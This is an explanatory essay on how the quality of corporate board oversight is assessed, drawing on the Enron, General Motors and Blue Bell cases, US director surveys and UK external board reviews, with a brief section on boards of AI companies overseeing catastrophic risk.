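# Board effectiveness evaluations and how the quality of board oversight can be assessed

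## What boards oversee and what it takes to judge them

A board of directors is the group with final authority over a company. Shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint a chief executive, and the chief executive runs the business. A board evaluation is an attempt to judge how well the directors do their job. Many boards evaluate themselves once a year. Consultants, bank supervisors, rating firms, courts and disaster inquiries also judge boards, using different evidence and for different reasons.

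The usual British definition of corporate governance, "the system by which companies are directed and controlled", comes from the Cadbury Committee, which wrote the country's first governance code in 1992. The introduction to the Financial Reporting Council's *UK Corporate Governance Code* (2024) repeats it. Boards are responsible for that system, while shareholders appoint the directors and auditors and satisfy themselves that a suitable structure exists. Americans tend to list the board's powers instead. Steven Boivie, a management professor at Texas A&M University, gave a typical list in Carrier Management's *How effective is a board of directors at overseeing company executives* (2016): the board hires and fires the chief executive, sets their pay, approves or rejects major strategic decisions, and advises the top managers.

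Managers run the company, doing work such as designing a car or choosing a supplier. The board oversees them by learning what they are doing, questioning it, and stopping or changing it where needed. Most directors of a large listed company are non-executive directors (outside directors, in the US), who serve part-time and have no management job there. They learn about the business mainly from the board pack (the papers they receive before each meeting) and from what executives tell them in meetings.

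*The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes the fairly ordinary routine of the board at Enron, a Houston energy trader. The board normally met five times a year. Much of its work happened in five committees, small groups of directors that each handled one subject and reported back to the full board. They covered executive, finance, audit, pay and nomination matters. The finance committee approved any deal worth $75 million or more. Committee meetings ran for one to two hours, as did the full board meeting that followed. Directors spent between two hours and two days preparing. They had routine contact with fewer than a dozen senior officers in a company of more than 20,000 employees.

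Directors can also find it hard to use a power they formally hold. At Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, one man was both chief executive and chairman. In February 2016 the board voted to separate the jobs. He threatened to resign as chief executive, so the directors voted again, and all but two voted to make him chairman again. This account comes from a shareholder's complaint, as summarised by Strine (2019) in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a Delaware Supreme Court ruling.

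### How a warning gets lost on the way up

In one unusually well-documented case, a safety warning at General Motors took about ten years to reach the boardroom. The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and some other cars turned so easily that a knock to the key could move it from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. This shut off the engine, power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not deploy in a crash.

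In 2014 GM hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why the ignition switch recall had taken so long. He told a Senate subcommittee that a single engineer had approved the switch although it fell far below GM's own specification (Valukas, 2014, *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*). Other engineers soon learned that the cars were stalling, but because they did not know that the airbags did not work when the switch was in the accessory position, they treated the stalling as a customer annoyance and argued over whether a fix was worth the money. In February 2005 GM told dealers about the problem and suggested that customers take unnecessary items off their key chains. The next month engineers brought two "best solutions" to an internal committee, but neither improved the switch (Valukas, 2014, *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*).

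So the warning went missing at the first step, when the people who understood the part put it in the wrong category. A director who asked for "all safety issues" in 2005 would not have received this one.

In 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a stronger one but kept the old part number, so the records did not show the change. Investigators later saw that crash data changed sharply around the 2008 model year and could not work out why. In 2007 GM had an electronic copy of a report in which an outside crash investigator connected the switch to the airbags, but no engineer working on the switches reported seeing it until 2014, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). GM also kept a defect database for reporting to the federal regulator, but Glasscock (2015), in *In re General Motors Company Derivative Litigation*, a ruling on a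 shareholder lawsuit, noted that it left out the company's own problem-tracking system and its service bulletins.

GM's lawyers had the next chance to act. From 2010 onwards, outside firms defending GM in crash cases warned its legal department that juries might award punitive damages. In April 2012, one firm linked the airbag failures to the switch. But in-house committees could settle cases for up to $5 million, and only larger settlements went to the general counsel, GM's top lawyer. In 2013 a law firm advised that a jury would almost certainly find the switch unreasonably dangerous. GM settled that case for $5 million, and the general counsel never heard about it.

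By the end of 2013, the faulty ignition switch had come before a GM executive committee that had the power to act, but the committee asked for more data. GM's habits made each step worse. The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released* describes staff who were reluctant to report problems to their superiors or put safety concerns in writing. GM decided on 31 January 2014 to issue a recall, and its board learned of the defect in February. By the time shareholders sued, GM's compensation fund had accepted 23 death claims.

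Meanwhile, GM's directors reviewed customers' complaint letters, satisfaction surveys and warranty costs per vehicle, and product quality was on their list of the company's top 25 risks. Someone who sat in on every board meeting from 2010 to 2013 would have seen directors take an interest in quality but heard nothing about the ignition switch. To find the weakness, that observer would have had to look outside the meetings and ask what kinds of information could never reach the board. Valukas found that no single board committee was responsible for vehicle safety, and that the board's system did not require anyone to report serious defects to it.

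### Structure, conduct and effect

An assessment of a board can measure its structure, its conduct and its effect. Structure, meaning who sits on the board and which committees exist, is the easiest to measure because most of it appears in public filings. Measuring conduct, meaning what the directors ask, learn and decide, requires access to minutes or meetings. Measuring effect, meaning whether the company then acts differently, requires finding out what managers did with the board's decisions.

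Enron's board did very well on structure. In 2000 *Chief Executive* magazine named it one of the five best in the US and praised the directors' credentials and attendance, as Johnson (2002) recalled in the *Washington Post*. Robert Jaedicke, a former dean of Stanford's business school, chaired the audit committee, which also included a former head of the federal commodity futures regulator. In testimony published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, Jaedicke described initiatives begun in 1999 to ensure that the audit committee remained a "best practices" committee.

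Enron's board appears to have overseen the company poorly. According to minutes from 1999 and 2000, the audit committee rarely spent more than 75 minutes with Enron's executives. Directors could recall only two occasions in many years when anyone had dissented from a vote. In February 1999 the audit committee heard that Enron's accounting practices "push limits" and were "at the edge" of what was acceptable. Revenue rose from $40 billion in 1999 to $100 billion in 2000, and apparently no director asked how. Senate investigators counted more than a dozen such warning signs over three years.

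Enron's board failed on effect. Before the company went bankrupt in December 2001, the board three times approved an arrangement under which the chief financial officer ran private funds that did business with Enron. This was a plain conflict of interest, and the board ordered controls to contain the danger. The outside directors' lawyer, W. Neil Eggleston, later argued in their defence that they had received incomplete and inaccurate information and that "the controls they ordered were not followed". This may be a fair defence of the directors' honesty, but it also describes oversight without effect, since the company carried on as before despite the board's instructions.

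Enron's board passed on structure, but the Senate investigators found that financial ties to the company, such as consulting contracts, had compromised some directors' independence. Eggleston called the ties insignificant. The board might have scored lower on a stricter structural test, but that test would still have missed the problem with the controls.

### Reliability, validity and assurance

Suppose two consultants separately interview the same ten directors in the same month, and one rates the board strong while the other rates it weak. Their method has poor reliability, meaning that separate assessments of the same board do not agree, and the scores depend partly on which consultant does the assessment.

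Validity is how far an assessment measures what it claims to measure. Attendance is highly reliable, since anyone who counts the names in the minutes gets the same figure, but it has little validity as a measure of oversight because a director can attend every meeting and ask nothing. Questionnaires about how well directors work together have a similar weakness. Enron's directors uniformly described their relations as harmonious, and would presumably have given themselves the highest rating. Predictive validity is a narrower and harder test of whether boards with good scores go on to have fewer failures than boards with bad ones.

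Assurance is an independent opinion, given to people who rely on it, that a stated claim is true. In a financial audit, for example, a company claims that its accounts are fair, an outside auditor checks them, and investors rely on the auditor's opinion. A consultant who privately tells a chairman that the board pack is too long may be giving good advice, but it is not assurance, because the company has made no stated claim and nobody outside it is relying on the answer. Independence also matters. Senate investigators faulted Enron's board for letting Arthur Andersen audit the company's accounts while also selling it consulting and internal audit work.

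### Why there is no agreed standard

Anyone who invents a new way to assess boards has no trusted test to check it against, unlike a hospital, which can check a quick blood test against a slower one that everyone trusts.

Governance codes mostly don't set a standard for judging boards, understandably, because companies differ too much. The OECD says its Principles of Corporate Governance, which serve as an international reference, are non-binding and do not aim at detailed prescriptions. Under Britain's "comply or explain" approach, a company follows each provision of the code or says why it has not. A 2003 review of non-executive directors backed that approach, according to the Financial Reporting Council's *Corporate Governance (overview)*. The Council's *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* tells directors "there is no one way to do this" when discussing how they should set the tone for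 a company. It also offers advice on risk committees but notes that the code does not treat them as necessary.

Results are an unreliable measure of oversight, because careful boards sometimes preside over disasters and negligent ones can be lucky for years. Results also arrive late. GM's engineers were already discussing the ignition switch in 2004, the company went through bankruptcy in 2009 with a reconstituted board, and the scandal broke in 2014, so it is hard to say which board's oversight the deaths reflect. Hindsight bias also distorts judgment, because warnings look far more obvious once people know the outcome.

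Experts also disagree about how much to expect of a board. In *Are boards designed to fail* (2016), Boivie and his co-authors argued that directors are badly placed to monitor managers at all, because of limits on how they obtain, process and share information. Their summary in FM magazine, *Overcoming barriers to effective board oversight*, says that they examined almost 300 research articles and identified ten barriers. But the investigation that Enron's board commissioned into its own failure concluded that more aggressive directors could have prevented the abuses, or at least discovered them sooner. If Boivie is right, nearly all boards would fail a standard that required them to catch something like the GM switch, though a standard low enough for most to meet might not protect anyone.

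### The legal minimum

The law does set a fixed standard, though a low one. In Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, directors owe the Caremark duty, named after a 1996 case. As Strine stated it, directors must make a good-faith effort to put in place a reasonable board-level system of monitoring and reporting, and must then monitor it. They breach the duty if they set up no system or consciously ignore the one they have. To show that directors ignored a system, shareholders generally have to point to "red flags", signs of trouble that the directors saw and disregarded.

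Strine's ruling concerned Blue Bell, whose ice cream carried listeria in 2015 and killed three people. The complaint alleged that managers had received five positive tests for the bacterium in 2013 and ten more in 2014. Over the same period, the board's only recorded discussion of food safety was a remark that a sanitation audit had gone well. The board had no food safety committee and did not require managers to report on the subject. The court let the suit proceed without deciding whether the allegations were true. A later ruling on Boeing applied the same duty to aircraft safety.

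Glasscock dismissed the GM suit. GM's board had committees, risk presentations and quality reports, so in his view the shareholders were only complaining that it should have had a better system. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal for the same reasons in *In re General Motors Company Derivative Litigation* (2016). Critics thought this far too lenient. *The Management Friendly Nature of Delaware Courts*, a commentary on the law blog The Race to the Bottom, objected that directors had no obligation to make the system robust enough to bring safety problems to them. But Strine wrote that his court was not examining after the fact how effective a compliance system had been, so a board can satisfy Caremark even if its system failed to alert it to a problem.

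### The question for AI companies

Some AI companies now have boards whose job includes overseeing catastrophic risk, the possibility of rare but very large harm, such as mass deaths or loss of control of an AI system. Could any assessment method show, before a catastrophe happens, that such a board is doing this job?

One obstacle is that the harm is rare. GM's defect led to stalled cars, crashes and lawsuits, and people inside the company still took a decade to understand it. A disaster that has never happened leaves far fewer signs, and years without one are weak evidence of safety, for statistical reasons that the nuclear industry has had to face. The subject is also technical. GM's own specialists misjudged the defect, and directors who depend on specialists will usually repeat their mistakes. Recruiting experts to the board is not enough to solve this, since Enron's board failed even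 though its directors had considerable expertise in accounting and derivatives.

Board meetings are private. Nearly everything in this section about what directors heard and said came out only after the damage was done, from people with unusual access. The Senate subcommittee issued more than 50 subpoenas over Enron and interviewed 13 directors for three to eight hours each. Valukas's team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents. The Blue Bell shareholder used a legal right to inspect the company's books. The editors of *Chief Executive* had no such access when they praised Enron's board in 2000 for its credentials and attendance record.

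## Yearly self-evaluations by US listed boards

Directors sit in every board meeting, while magazine editors and investors lack that access. Since rewriting its governance rules after the scandals at Enron, WorldCom and Tyco, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) has told the boards of its listed companies to evaluate themselves at least once a year. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, approved the final text of the rules on 4 November 2003 (NYSE, 2003). The book chapter *Assessing Board Performance* quotes section 303A.09, under which a board should evaluate itself "to determine whether it and its committees are functioning effectively".

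The exchange left nearly everything else to the boards. It did not define "effectively", prescribe a method or ask companies to publish the results. Korn Ferry's *Mirror, mirror on the board* points out that companies need not review individual directors and can comply with just a survey or a group discussion. Nasdaq, where Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia are listed, has no matching rule, but many of its companies evaluate their boards anyway as a matter of good governance, according to Mondaq's *Board Self-Evaluations*.

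### A typical year

The nominating and governance committee, which also picks board candidates, usually runs the self-evaluation. Kelley Drye's *Checklist of Routine Annual Activities To Be Completed By NYSE-Listed Companies* has this committee lead the board's self-assessment and evaluate its own work. NYSE rules allow only independent directors on the committee, as Cleary Gottlieb's *An Overview of the Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee* explains, so the chief executive has no formal part in running the evaluation. In practice, the company's general counsel or corporate secretary often drafts the questionnaire, sometimes by editing last year's.

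Each director then gets a form with a list of statements to score, perhaps from 1 to 5, and space for comments. The statements might be that the board pack arrives early enough to read, that meetings leave time for discussion, or that the board understands the company's main risks. Part of the form should cover whether the board carried out its specific duties, according to CCBJ's *Key Issues In Board Self-Evaluations*. Some boards hold interviews instead of, or as well as, using the form. Among companies in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, half of those that described their method in detail in 2025 used interviews, according to Morrison (2025), in *Benchmarking Board Evaluation Disclosure Practices*.

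Someone, usually the lawyer or the committee's chair, averages the scores, removes the names from the comments and writes a short summary. The directors discuss it at a meeting, often after the executives have left the room, and may agree on a few changes. The company then describes the process in its proxy statement, the document shareholders receive before the annual meeting.

The recruitment and consulting firm Korn Ferry and the law firm Gibson Dunn read these statements every year. In 2025, 485 of the S&P 500 companies disclosed something about their evaluations, and 424 of them gave some detail. Just over half said that they assessed the board, its committees and individual directors. Investors can usually find out that the directors filled in a questionnaire, but not how they answered it. *Annual State of Board Evaluations in the U.S 2025* (Goodman, Abbamonte and colleagues, 2025)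 found that companies said little about what they had done with the results, and that fewer reported any changes than before.

### What directors think of it

Since outsiders rarely see the completed evaluation forms, most of the evidence comes from surveys of directors. Firms that sell advice to boards run most of these surveys, and they have an interest in finding that boards need help.

In the summer of 2016, researchers at Stanford Graduate School of Business and the consulting firm The Miles Group surveyed 187 directors of public and private companies. Of the companies that evaluated their boards, 55% evaluated individual directors, and only 36% of respondents thought their company did a very good job of assessing individuals accurately. Yet 78% were satisfied with their evaluations overall. An article by the researchers, published by The Miles Group, described the sample as 187 boards.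 It concluded that most evaluations fail to identify and correct poor performance by individual members. That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the survey supports, because a director who would not call an assessment "very good" may still think it adequate.

In *Sustaining Boardroom Performance* (2016), by the leadership consultancy RHR, 48% of directors called their board's evaluation process very effective and another 42% called it somewhat effective. Nine in ten said they would value feedback on their own performance, but only 39% of boards gave any.

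The accounting and consulting firm PwC has much larger and newer samples. Its *2025 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2025) covered 638 directors of US public companies, 580 of whom answered a question about their board's assessment process. They could tick as many statements as they agreed with.

| Statement about the board's own assessment | Directors who ticked it |
| --- | --- |
| The process is effective | 68% |
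| Board leaders run it effectively | 59% |
| The board is sufficiently invested in it | 49% |
| There is sufficient follow-up | 47% |
| The board assesses individual directors | 27% |
| The survey gives a complete picture of performance | 22% |
| There are inherent limits to being frank | 22% |
| It is too much of a "check the box" exercise | 17% |

PwC reported in its headlines that 78% of directors do not believe their assessment gives a complete picture, and that 51% say their boards are insufficiently invested in it. Both figures count directors who left a box empty. The same method would imply that 83% of directors deny that assessments are a box-ticking exercise and 78% deny that there are limits to frankness, but PwC left those figures out of its headlines. An empty box might mean disagreement, but it might equally mean that the director had no opinion or was in a hurry.

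In 2021, 52% of about 800 directors told PwC that their assessments were a "check the box" exercise, according to Fortune (2021). Four years later, the figure was 17%. A change in the format of the question is a more likely explanation than such a large improvement in American boards.

The newest results, in PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), look worse for the boards. Of roughly 600 directors, 73% said that their assessment process could improve and 49% said that it was not candid enough. But this time PwC asked how the process could improve and what limited candour, and gave directors lists of answers to choose from. Most people shown a list of possible improvements will find one they like. Answers about challenging management, which is closer to oversight, followed the same pattern. In 2025, 95% of directors called their board very or somewhat effective at challenging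 management when necessary, while in 2026, 81% said that their board could challenge management on strategy more effectively. Both can be true, so an outsider cannot learn from either figure how much boards actually challenge management.

One result is more reliable because PwC has asked directors for years how many members of their board should be replaced. In 2021, 47% said at least one should be, and in both 2025 and 2026, 55% did. Many directors are therefore critical of their colleagues, and it is unclear why the yearly evaluation so seldom leads to much action on their criticisms.

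### Why it is often perfunctory

The simplest explanation is that directors are rating colleagues they will keep working with. When PwC asked the dissatisfied directors in 2025 why their board had not replaced anyone, a quarter blamed collegiality and personal relationships, and 21% said that replacing a director was awkward or took too long. In the Stanford survey, only 23% of respondents rated their boards very effective at giving direct feedback to fellow directors, and the researchers listed reaching consensus too quickly as a common failing.

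Directors do not seem keen to ask for criticism privately either. *When Directors Need Direction* (Larcker, Miles and colleagues, 2026) reports on Stanford's newest survey of directors, from spring 2025, which covered coaching and advice rather than evaluations. Only 18% of the 79 respondents had a paid coach, and only 22% of those asked the coach to collect feedback from their fellow directors. That is about three people, far too few for a firm conclusion, though the result is consistent with the others.

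The chair may also be to blame, because whoever runs the process influences which questions go on the form, which comments reach the summary and how long the board spends discussing it. A chair who dislikes conflict can limit the evaluation to topics such as the length of the board pack and the quality of the meeting room. The evidence for this explanation is thinner. In PwC's 2025 survey, only 34% of directors called their board's leader very effective at dealing with underperforming directors, against 80% for maintaining a strong relationship with the chief executive and other executives. But just 16% of the dissatisfied directors blamed a leader's unwillingness to have difficult conversations, and 59% of all respondents thought their leaders ran the assessment well. Some chairs probably do suppress criticism, but the surveys don't show that most do.

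Company lawyers often suggest that boards use interviews instead of forms, write only a brief summary, and have a standing policy of destroying the notes, because written comments could be used against directors in court. During discovery in an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a shareholder in a Delaware company can seek some of its records before suing. If a director writes on an evaluation form that the board never hears about safety, and people later die, the shareholders' lawyers could present that sentence as a red flag in a Caremark suit.

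The worry is reasonable, since company records helped the Blue Bell suit proceed. But the court relied on what the board's minutes contained and omitted, and neither the Blue Bell nor the GM ruling depended on a self-evaluation. A written record can also protect directors, since a record that the board found a weakness and fixed it is good evidence that it tried.

Fear of lawsuits also explains only part of the problem. It accounts for thin paperwork, but if it were the main cause, directors would still be blunt with each other in conversation, and the Stanford respondents mostly did not describe boards like that. Awkwardness between colleagues better explains why directors hold back. Fear of lawsuits still makes a board harder to assess later, because even a frank discussion may go unrecorded.

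### What a private talk can achieve

Defenders of self-evaluation would reply to this criticism that the exercise exists to help the board, and that directors will admit more in private, with nothing at stake, than they would for publication. In their view, a conversation that leads directors to ask for better board papers is worthwhile even if investors never hear about it.

There is some evidence that boards act on their self-evaluations. In a 2025 PwC survey of 577 directors, only 27% said their boards had made no changes in response to the last assessment. The most common changes were adding expertise to the board (29%) and giving management feedback on the format or content of board materials (28%). Another 16% had moved areas of oversight between committees, and 13% had decided not to renominate a director. A director whom one colleague wants to replace may have the support of all the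 others, which could explain why that 13% is well below the 55% of directors who want a colleague replaced.

The feedback on board materials is the most relevant to oversight. According to PwC's *Governing what's next* (2026), 82% of directors still saw room to improve these materials.

Directors can also recognise some of their own weaknesses, but acting on them is harder. In the 2026 survey, 71% said their boards needed stronger skills in AI, more than twice the share for any other skill. Yet 81% of the same directors rated a fit with the board's culture very important in a new colleague, while 27% said the same of specialised expertise such as AI or cybersecurity. Among those who wanted someone replaced, only 36% said their board considered skill gaps when planning succession.

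The directors reported all of these changes themselves, and nobody compared their boards with similar boards that skipped the evaluation. A board worried about AI might have recruited an expert anyway. The talks probably do some good, particularly with irritations that everyone has noticed but nobody has raised. They are much less suited to finding problems that no director knows about.

### When nine directors make the same mistake

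Averaging the scores on a questionnaire cancels out directors' errors only if those errors are independent. If they are, and there are enough directors, scores that are too generous should offset scores that are too harsh. But directors who read the same board pack and hear the same presentations will tend to be wrong in the same direction.

The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that each of n directors rates how well the board is overseeing safety, and that each rating equals the true quality plus an error. Call the variance of one director's error s² (variance is the average squared size of the error, so s is its typical size). Call the correlation between any two directors' errors r, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. The errors then add up to a total whose variance has two parts: n terms of s², one for each director, and n(n−1) terms of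 rs², one for each ordered pair of directors. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

s²[r + (1−r)/n]

If nine directors make independent errors, r is 0 and the variance of their average falls to 0.11s². If r is 0.6, it falls only to 0.64s², about what one and a half independent directors would give. Adding directors hardly helps, because it shrinks (1−r)/n but not r, so a board of 100 would still have a variance of 0.60s². The 0.6 is assumed for illustration, and the true figure will vary by board and question. It should be low when directors are asked whether meetings run too long, which each can judge from experience, and high when they are asked whether management is passing on bad news.

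Shared errors also make the ratings look more reliable than they are, because much of the directors' agreement comes from what they have all read or all failed to hear. If s is 2 points on a ten-point scale and r is 0.6, the nine scores will typically lie about 1.3 points from their own average, closer together than if the errors were independent. Someone who knew only the scores and applied the usual formula, dividing that spread by the square root of nine, would estimate the average's typical error at about 0.4 points, when it is really 1.6 points.

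GM's directors were in roughly this position before the ignition switch recall. A questionnaire asking them whether the board received good information on product quality might well have produced high scores and little disagreement. An AI company's directors would have the same difficulty if all they knew about a model's dangerous capabilities came from one briefing by one internal team.

In the Stanford survey on coaching, 86% of directors took advice from an informal circle, which most often included board members of unaffiliated companies. These advisers can bring a fresh view of strategy, but they are not much help with the company's internal problems, because most of what they know about those problems will come from the director.

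People inside the company who do not depend on the board pack are a better source than directors, and they rate boards noticeably lower. PwC and The Conference Board's *Board effectiveness* (2026) found that 41% of 523 senior executives rated their board excellent or good. Corporate Compliance Insights' *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026) reports a figure of 17% among executives who rarely dealt with the board. These executives may know too little about the board's work, or may resent a board that asks awkward questions, so their scores are not a reliable standard for checking the directors' own. But their errors will differ from the directors' errors, so their views can still add something that even an independent outside reviewer will miss by interviewing only the nine directors.

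## External board reviews under the UK Corporate Governance Code

Board self-evaluations are so polite most obviously because directors have to keep working with one another, and an outside reviewer is free of that pressure. American exchanges let boards decide whether to hire an outside reviewer. Under the UK Corporate Governance Code, the boards of FTSE 350 companies (the 350 largest on the London Stock Exchange) should hire one at least every three years. The reviewer writes a private report for the directors, and the annual report includes a summary for shareholders.

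### How the rule developed

In 2003 the Code first called for boards to evaluate themselves, their committees and their individual directors every year, and to describe the process in the annual report. In 2010 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the regulator that writes the Code, added the three-yearly external review for FTSE 350 companies. It also told companies to disclose any other connection with the reviewer. This history comes from the Chartered Governance Institute's *Review of the effectiveness of independent board evaluation in the UK listed sector* (2021), which the government requested.

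By 2018 the FRC was worried that some external reviews were not thorough and that companies revealed too little about them, so it expanded what companies should disclose. A company should now explain how much contact the reviewer had with the board and individual directors, which should let shareholders tell whether the reviewer interviewed everyone or only sent out a questionnaire. It should also report the review's results, what the board did in response, and how the review will affect the board's membership.

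The 2024 Code made only small changes to the provisions on external board reviews. The law firm White & Case's marked-up *Comparison of 2018 UK Corporate Governance Code and 2024 UK Corporate Governance Code* (2024) shows that chairs previously had only to "consider having" regular external reviews and should now "commission" them. The three-year interval still applies only to FTSE 350 companies, and the chair should still act on the results.

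The FRC also replaced the term "board evaluation" with "board performance review" from 1 January 2025, according to *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024 Key Changes*. The new term was meant to lower expectations. The Chartered Governance Institute had recommended the change because "evaluation" implied an objective standard for judging every board, and perhaps one correct way of doing it.

### Comply or explain

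Companies may depart from these provisions, but the Financial Conduct Authority's Listing Rules require them to explain why. Shareholders can then question the directors or vote against them. This flexibility is useful because a board whose members nearly all joined last month, for example, may not learn much from a review. But it also means that the FRC, which reads a sample of annual reports each year, mostly judges how well companies explain themselves.

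The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) covered 100 randomly selected companies, 79 of them in the FTSE 350. Eight had departed from the provision on external reviews. The FRC paraphrased one weak explanation, in which a company said its anonymous questionnaire was enough to get honest answers. The FRC wanted such companies to give the date of their last external review, their reason for not holding one that year, and some idea of when they would hold the next.

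It then gave an example of a stronger explanation. The company's external review had been due in 2021, but the nomination committee decided each year that it would be of limited benefit because so many directors were joining and leaving. The board evaluated itself in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with the help of a third-party survey, and had not yet decided what to do in 2025. This explanation is clearer than the weak example, but the board still had not had its external review three years after it was due, during a period of upheaval when investors might particularly have wanted one.

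Departures from the Code have since become more common. The FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (November 2026) reported that 39 of 100 companies had departed from at least one provision, up from 25 a year earlier. That rise is slightly larger than chance would usually produce in samples of 100. The three most common subjects were annual board performance reviews, the chair's independence and the chair's length of service. The FRC does not regard the rise as a problem, provided companies explain their choices well, but it found the quality of explanations inconsistent.

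The FRC also looked at whether companies reported the results of what their boards did. It found some good examples in the passages on board reviews, but too often companies listed what the board had reviewed, discussed or decided without explaining what had changed. An investor can learn almost nothing about the board's effect from such a report.

### One review, from tender to published summary

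Cranswick, a large British meat producer, had its latest external review in late 2025 and early 2026 and published an unusually full account of it in *Board Performance Evaluation*. The chairman and the company secretary led a tender, with support from the non-executive directors. They appointed Ffion Hague of the firm Independent Board Evaluation, who had not worked for Cranswick before and had no other connection with it.

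Hague first met the chairman, the chief executive and the company secretary to learn about the business and agree the scope of the review. She then interviewed every director in person. The agreed topics included the board's membership, succession planning, decision-making, culture and the work of the committees. She read a range of board papers and the committees' terms of reference, which set out their responsibilities. She also interviewed senior executives who regularly deal with the board, and asked the external auditors about the audit committee. In January she watched the board and its committees meet.

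She discussed her initial conclusions with the chairman, and then all the directors received her report. She presented it at the March board meeting, and in May the board approved an action plan. Hague reviewed and approved the summary that Cranswick published.

This method is much better than averaging nine questionnaires because Hague heard from executives and auditors who do not depend on the board pack, and she could compare directors' accounts of their meetings with one she had observed. Her only obvious stakes in the answer were her reputation and the chance of being hired again.

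The published findings are less impressive. According to the summary, the board "provides a good balance of challenge and support to management", but the areas for development include greater clarity about what is expected of non-executives "in balancing support with robust challenge". Both statements could be true of a board that is effective overall but has one or two quiet members. They could also be a tactful way of saying that the non-executives do not challenge management enough. Investors cannot tell which is the case, and the difference matters a great deal for oversight.

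Hague's other main suggestions were for the board to spend less time on operational matters and more on strategy and risk, hold more meetings without executives, and give non-executives more contact with employees. The board included all three in its action plan. More contact with employees could help with the kind of problem GM had, where engineers knew things that never reached the directors.

Still, the review was mostly about how the board works, and the summary contains very little about what the directors know. The listed topics and findings do not include food safety, which must be one of a meat producer's most serious risks and which Blue Bell's directors hardly discussed before people died. Hague may well have asked about it. But even though this account is one of the fuller ones, a shareholder could not learn from it whether Cranswick's directors would hear about contamination in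 a factory.

### What the 2021 study found

In August 2018, the government's business department asked the Chartered Governance Institute, the professional body for company secretaries and other governance specialists, to study external board reviews. Institutional investors had told the department that reviews varied greatly in thoroughness, and some wanted minimum standards. The institute held a public consultation in 2019, followed by workshops with reviewers, companies and investors.

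In annual reports published in 2019, 38% of FTSE 350 companies said they had held an external review in the previous year. The Institute took this to suggest nearly full compliance over three years. But 38% a year adds up to 114% over three years, so some companies must have held reviews more often than required, or that year's figure was unusually high. In either case, other companies may have held none.

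In their 2020 reports, companies disclosed using 32 different reviewers, down from 51 in 2012. Two firms carried out 40% of the FTSE 350's external reviews, and one of them did more than a quarter of the total, while many others had only one or two clients. If about a third of the FTSE 350 commissions a review each year, the largest firm was doing roughly 30. The Institute thought the market might have driven out some less qualified reviewers. A firm that reviews 30 boards a year can also compare them in a way no director can, but any blind spot in its method would affect all 30.

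In a 2018 survey for a parliamentary group on corporate governance, 85% of respondents were satisfied with their most recent external review. This is weak evidence of the reviews' quality. A board may be satisfied because the reviewer found a serious weakness and helped to fix it, or because the reviewer found nothing awkward.

Many companies told investors little about their board evaluations. In 2020, 51% of FTSE 350 companies gave a good or detailed explanation of how they had carried out their evaluation, up from 41% in 2018. Only 46% outlined the results and the actions they had taken, slightly fewer than in 2018, even though the FRC had just asked companies to report both.

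The Chartered Governance Institute concluded that it could not reliably judge the overall quality of reviewers' work. It doubted that better disclosure would solve the problem, because there was no evidence that any method reliably indicated quality. Interviews and observed meetings are probably more informative than questionnaires, but nobody had shown that boards reviewed in that way went on to perform better.

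The reliability of external board reviews is unknown because companies ordinarily hire one reviewer at a time, which leaves no second opinion on the same board to compare with the first.

### Why reviewers don't give assurance

The Chartered Governance Institute found two views of what an external board review is for. Some see it as a way to help the board improve, with the published summary giving shareholders some comfort that the directors take the job seriously. Others see it as a way to establish whether the board is effective, with the summary giving assurance about how the board will perform in future. The Institute took the first view, as did a large majority of those it consulted, and wrote that companies do not employ reviewers to provide assurance to the board or to anyone outside it.

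Respondents feared that assurance would turn reviews into backward-looking compliance exercises, make directors less open with the reviewer, and lead outsiders to expect reviews to prevent failures. The argument about openness is the most persuasive. A director who thinks the chairman bullies people may tell a confidential adviser, but may well keep quiet if the adviser is going to publish a grade.

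But investors cannot then treat the existence of a review as evidence that a board is effective. The Institute seems less careful about this when it is selling services. Its web page *Board Performance Review*, which promotes its accreditation scheme for reviewers, says that reviews have improved decision-making and increased investor and public confidence in boards. It also says that all UK listed companies must have an independent review every three years. This is wrong because the interval applies only to FTSE 350 companies, and even they may instead explain why they have not followed it.

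In *Self or other*, Booth and Nordberg studied directors' attitudes to board evaluations, both self-run and externally facilitated. The directors accepted the principle of evaluation but had reservations about the value of questionnaires, and even about the honesty of the answers. That fits the American surveys, and it matters for external reviews too, because outside reviewers may use questionnaires instead of interviews. The FRC found in 2018 that a small majority of FTSE 250 companies, the smaller members of the FTSE 350, preferred questionnaires. Booth and Nordberg also noted that other countries had copied the British policy despite little research on how evaluations are carried out or what they achieve.

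### Who chooses the reviewer

The board chooses and pays the reviewer, agrees the scope, and decides what to do with the findings. In practice the chair has the most influence over these decisions, and the reviewer is also judging the chair's performance. An auditor has a similar conflict of interest, but shareholders vote on the auditor's appointment and the auditor must work to published standards. The Chartered Governance Institute asked whether shareholders should vote on reviewers as well. The idea had little support, even from investors, most of whom have many companies to follow.

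Selling other services makes the conflict worse. A reviewer who also coaches the executives might soften their criticism of the board to keep that work, or might find problems that their own firm sells services to fix. Search firms, which recruit directors, had largely stopped reviewing listed boards by the time of the study. The Institute proposed a voluntary ban on reviewers selling unrelated services to the same client, but many respondents objected that this might prevent useful follow-up work. It settled for disclosure, including whether the review fee was larger than the fees for all other services. Some investors worried that firms were offering cheap reviews to win more lucrative business.

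Directors often serve on several boards, and a less visible connection arises when a chair takes the same reviewer from one company to another. The Institute had no reliable figures but heard that this was not uncommon. It noted that a chair might do this because the reviewer was robust and insightful, or because the reviewer was neither.

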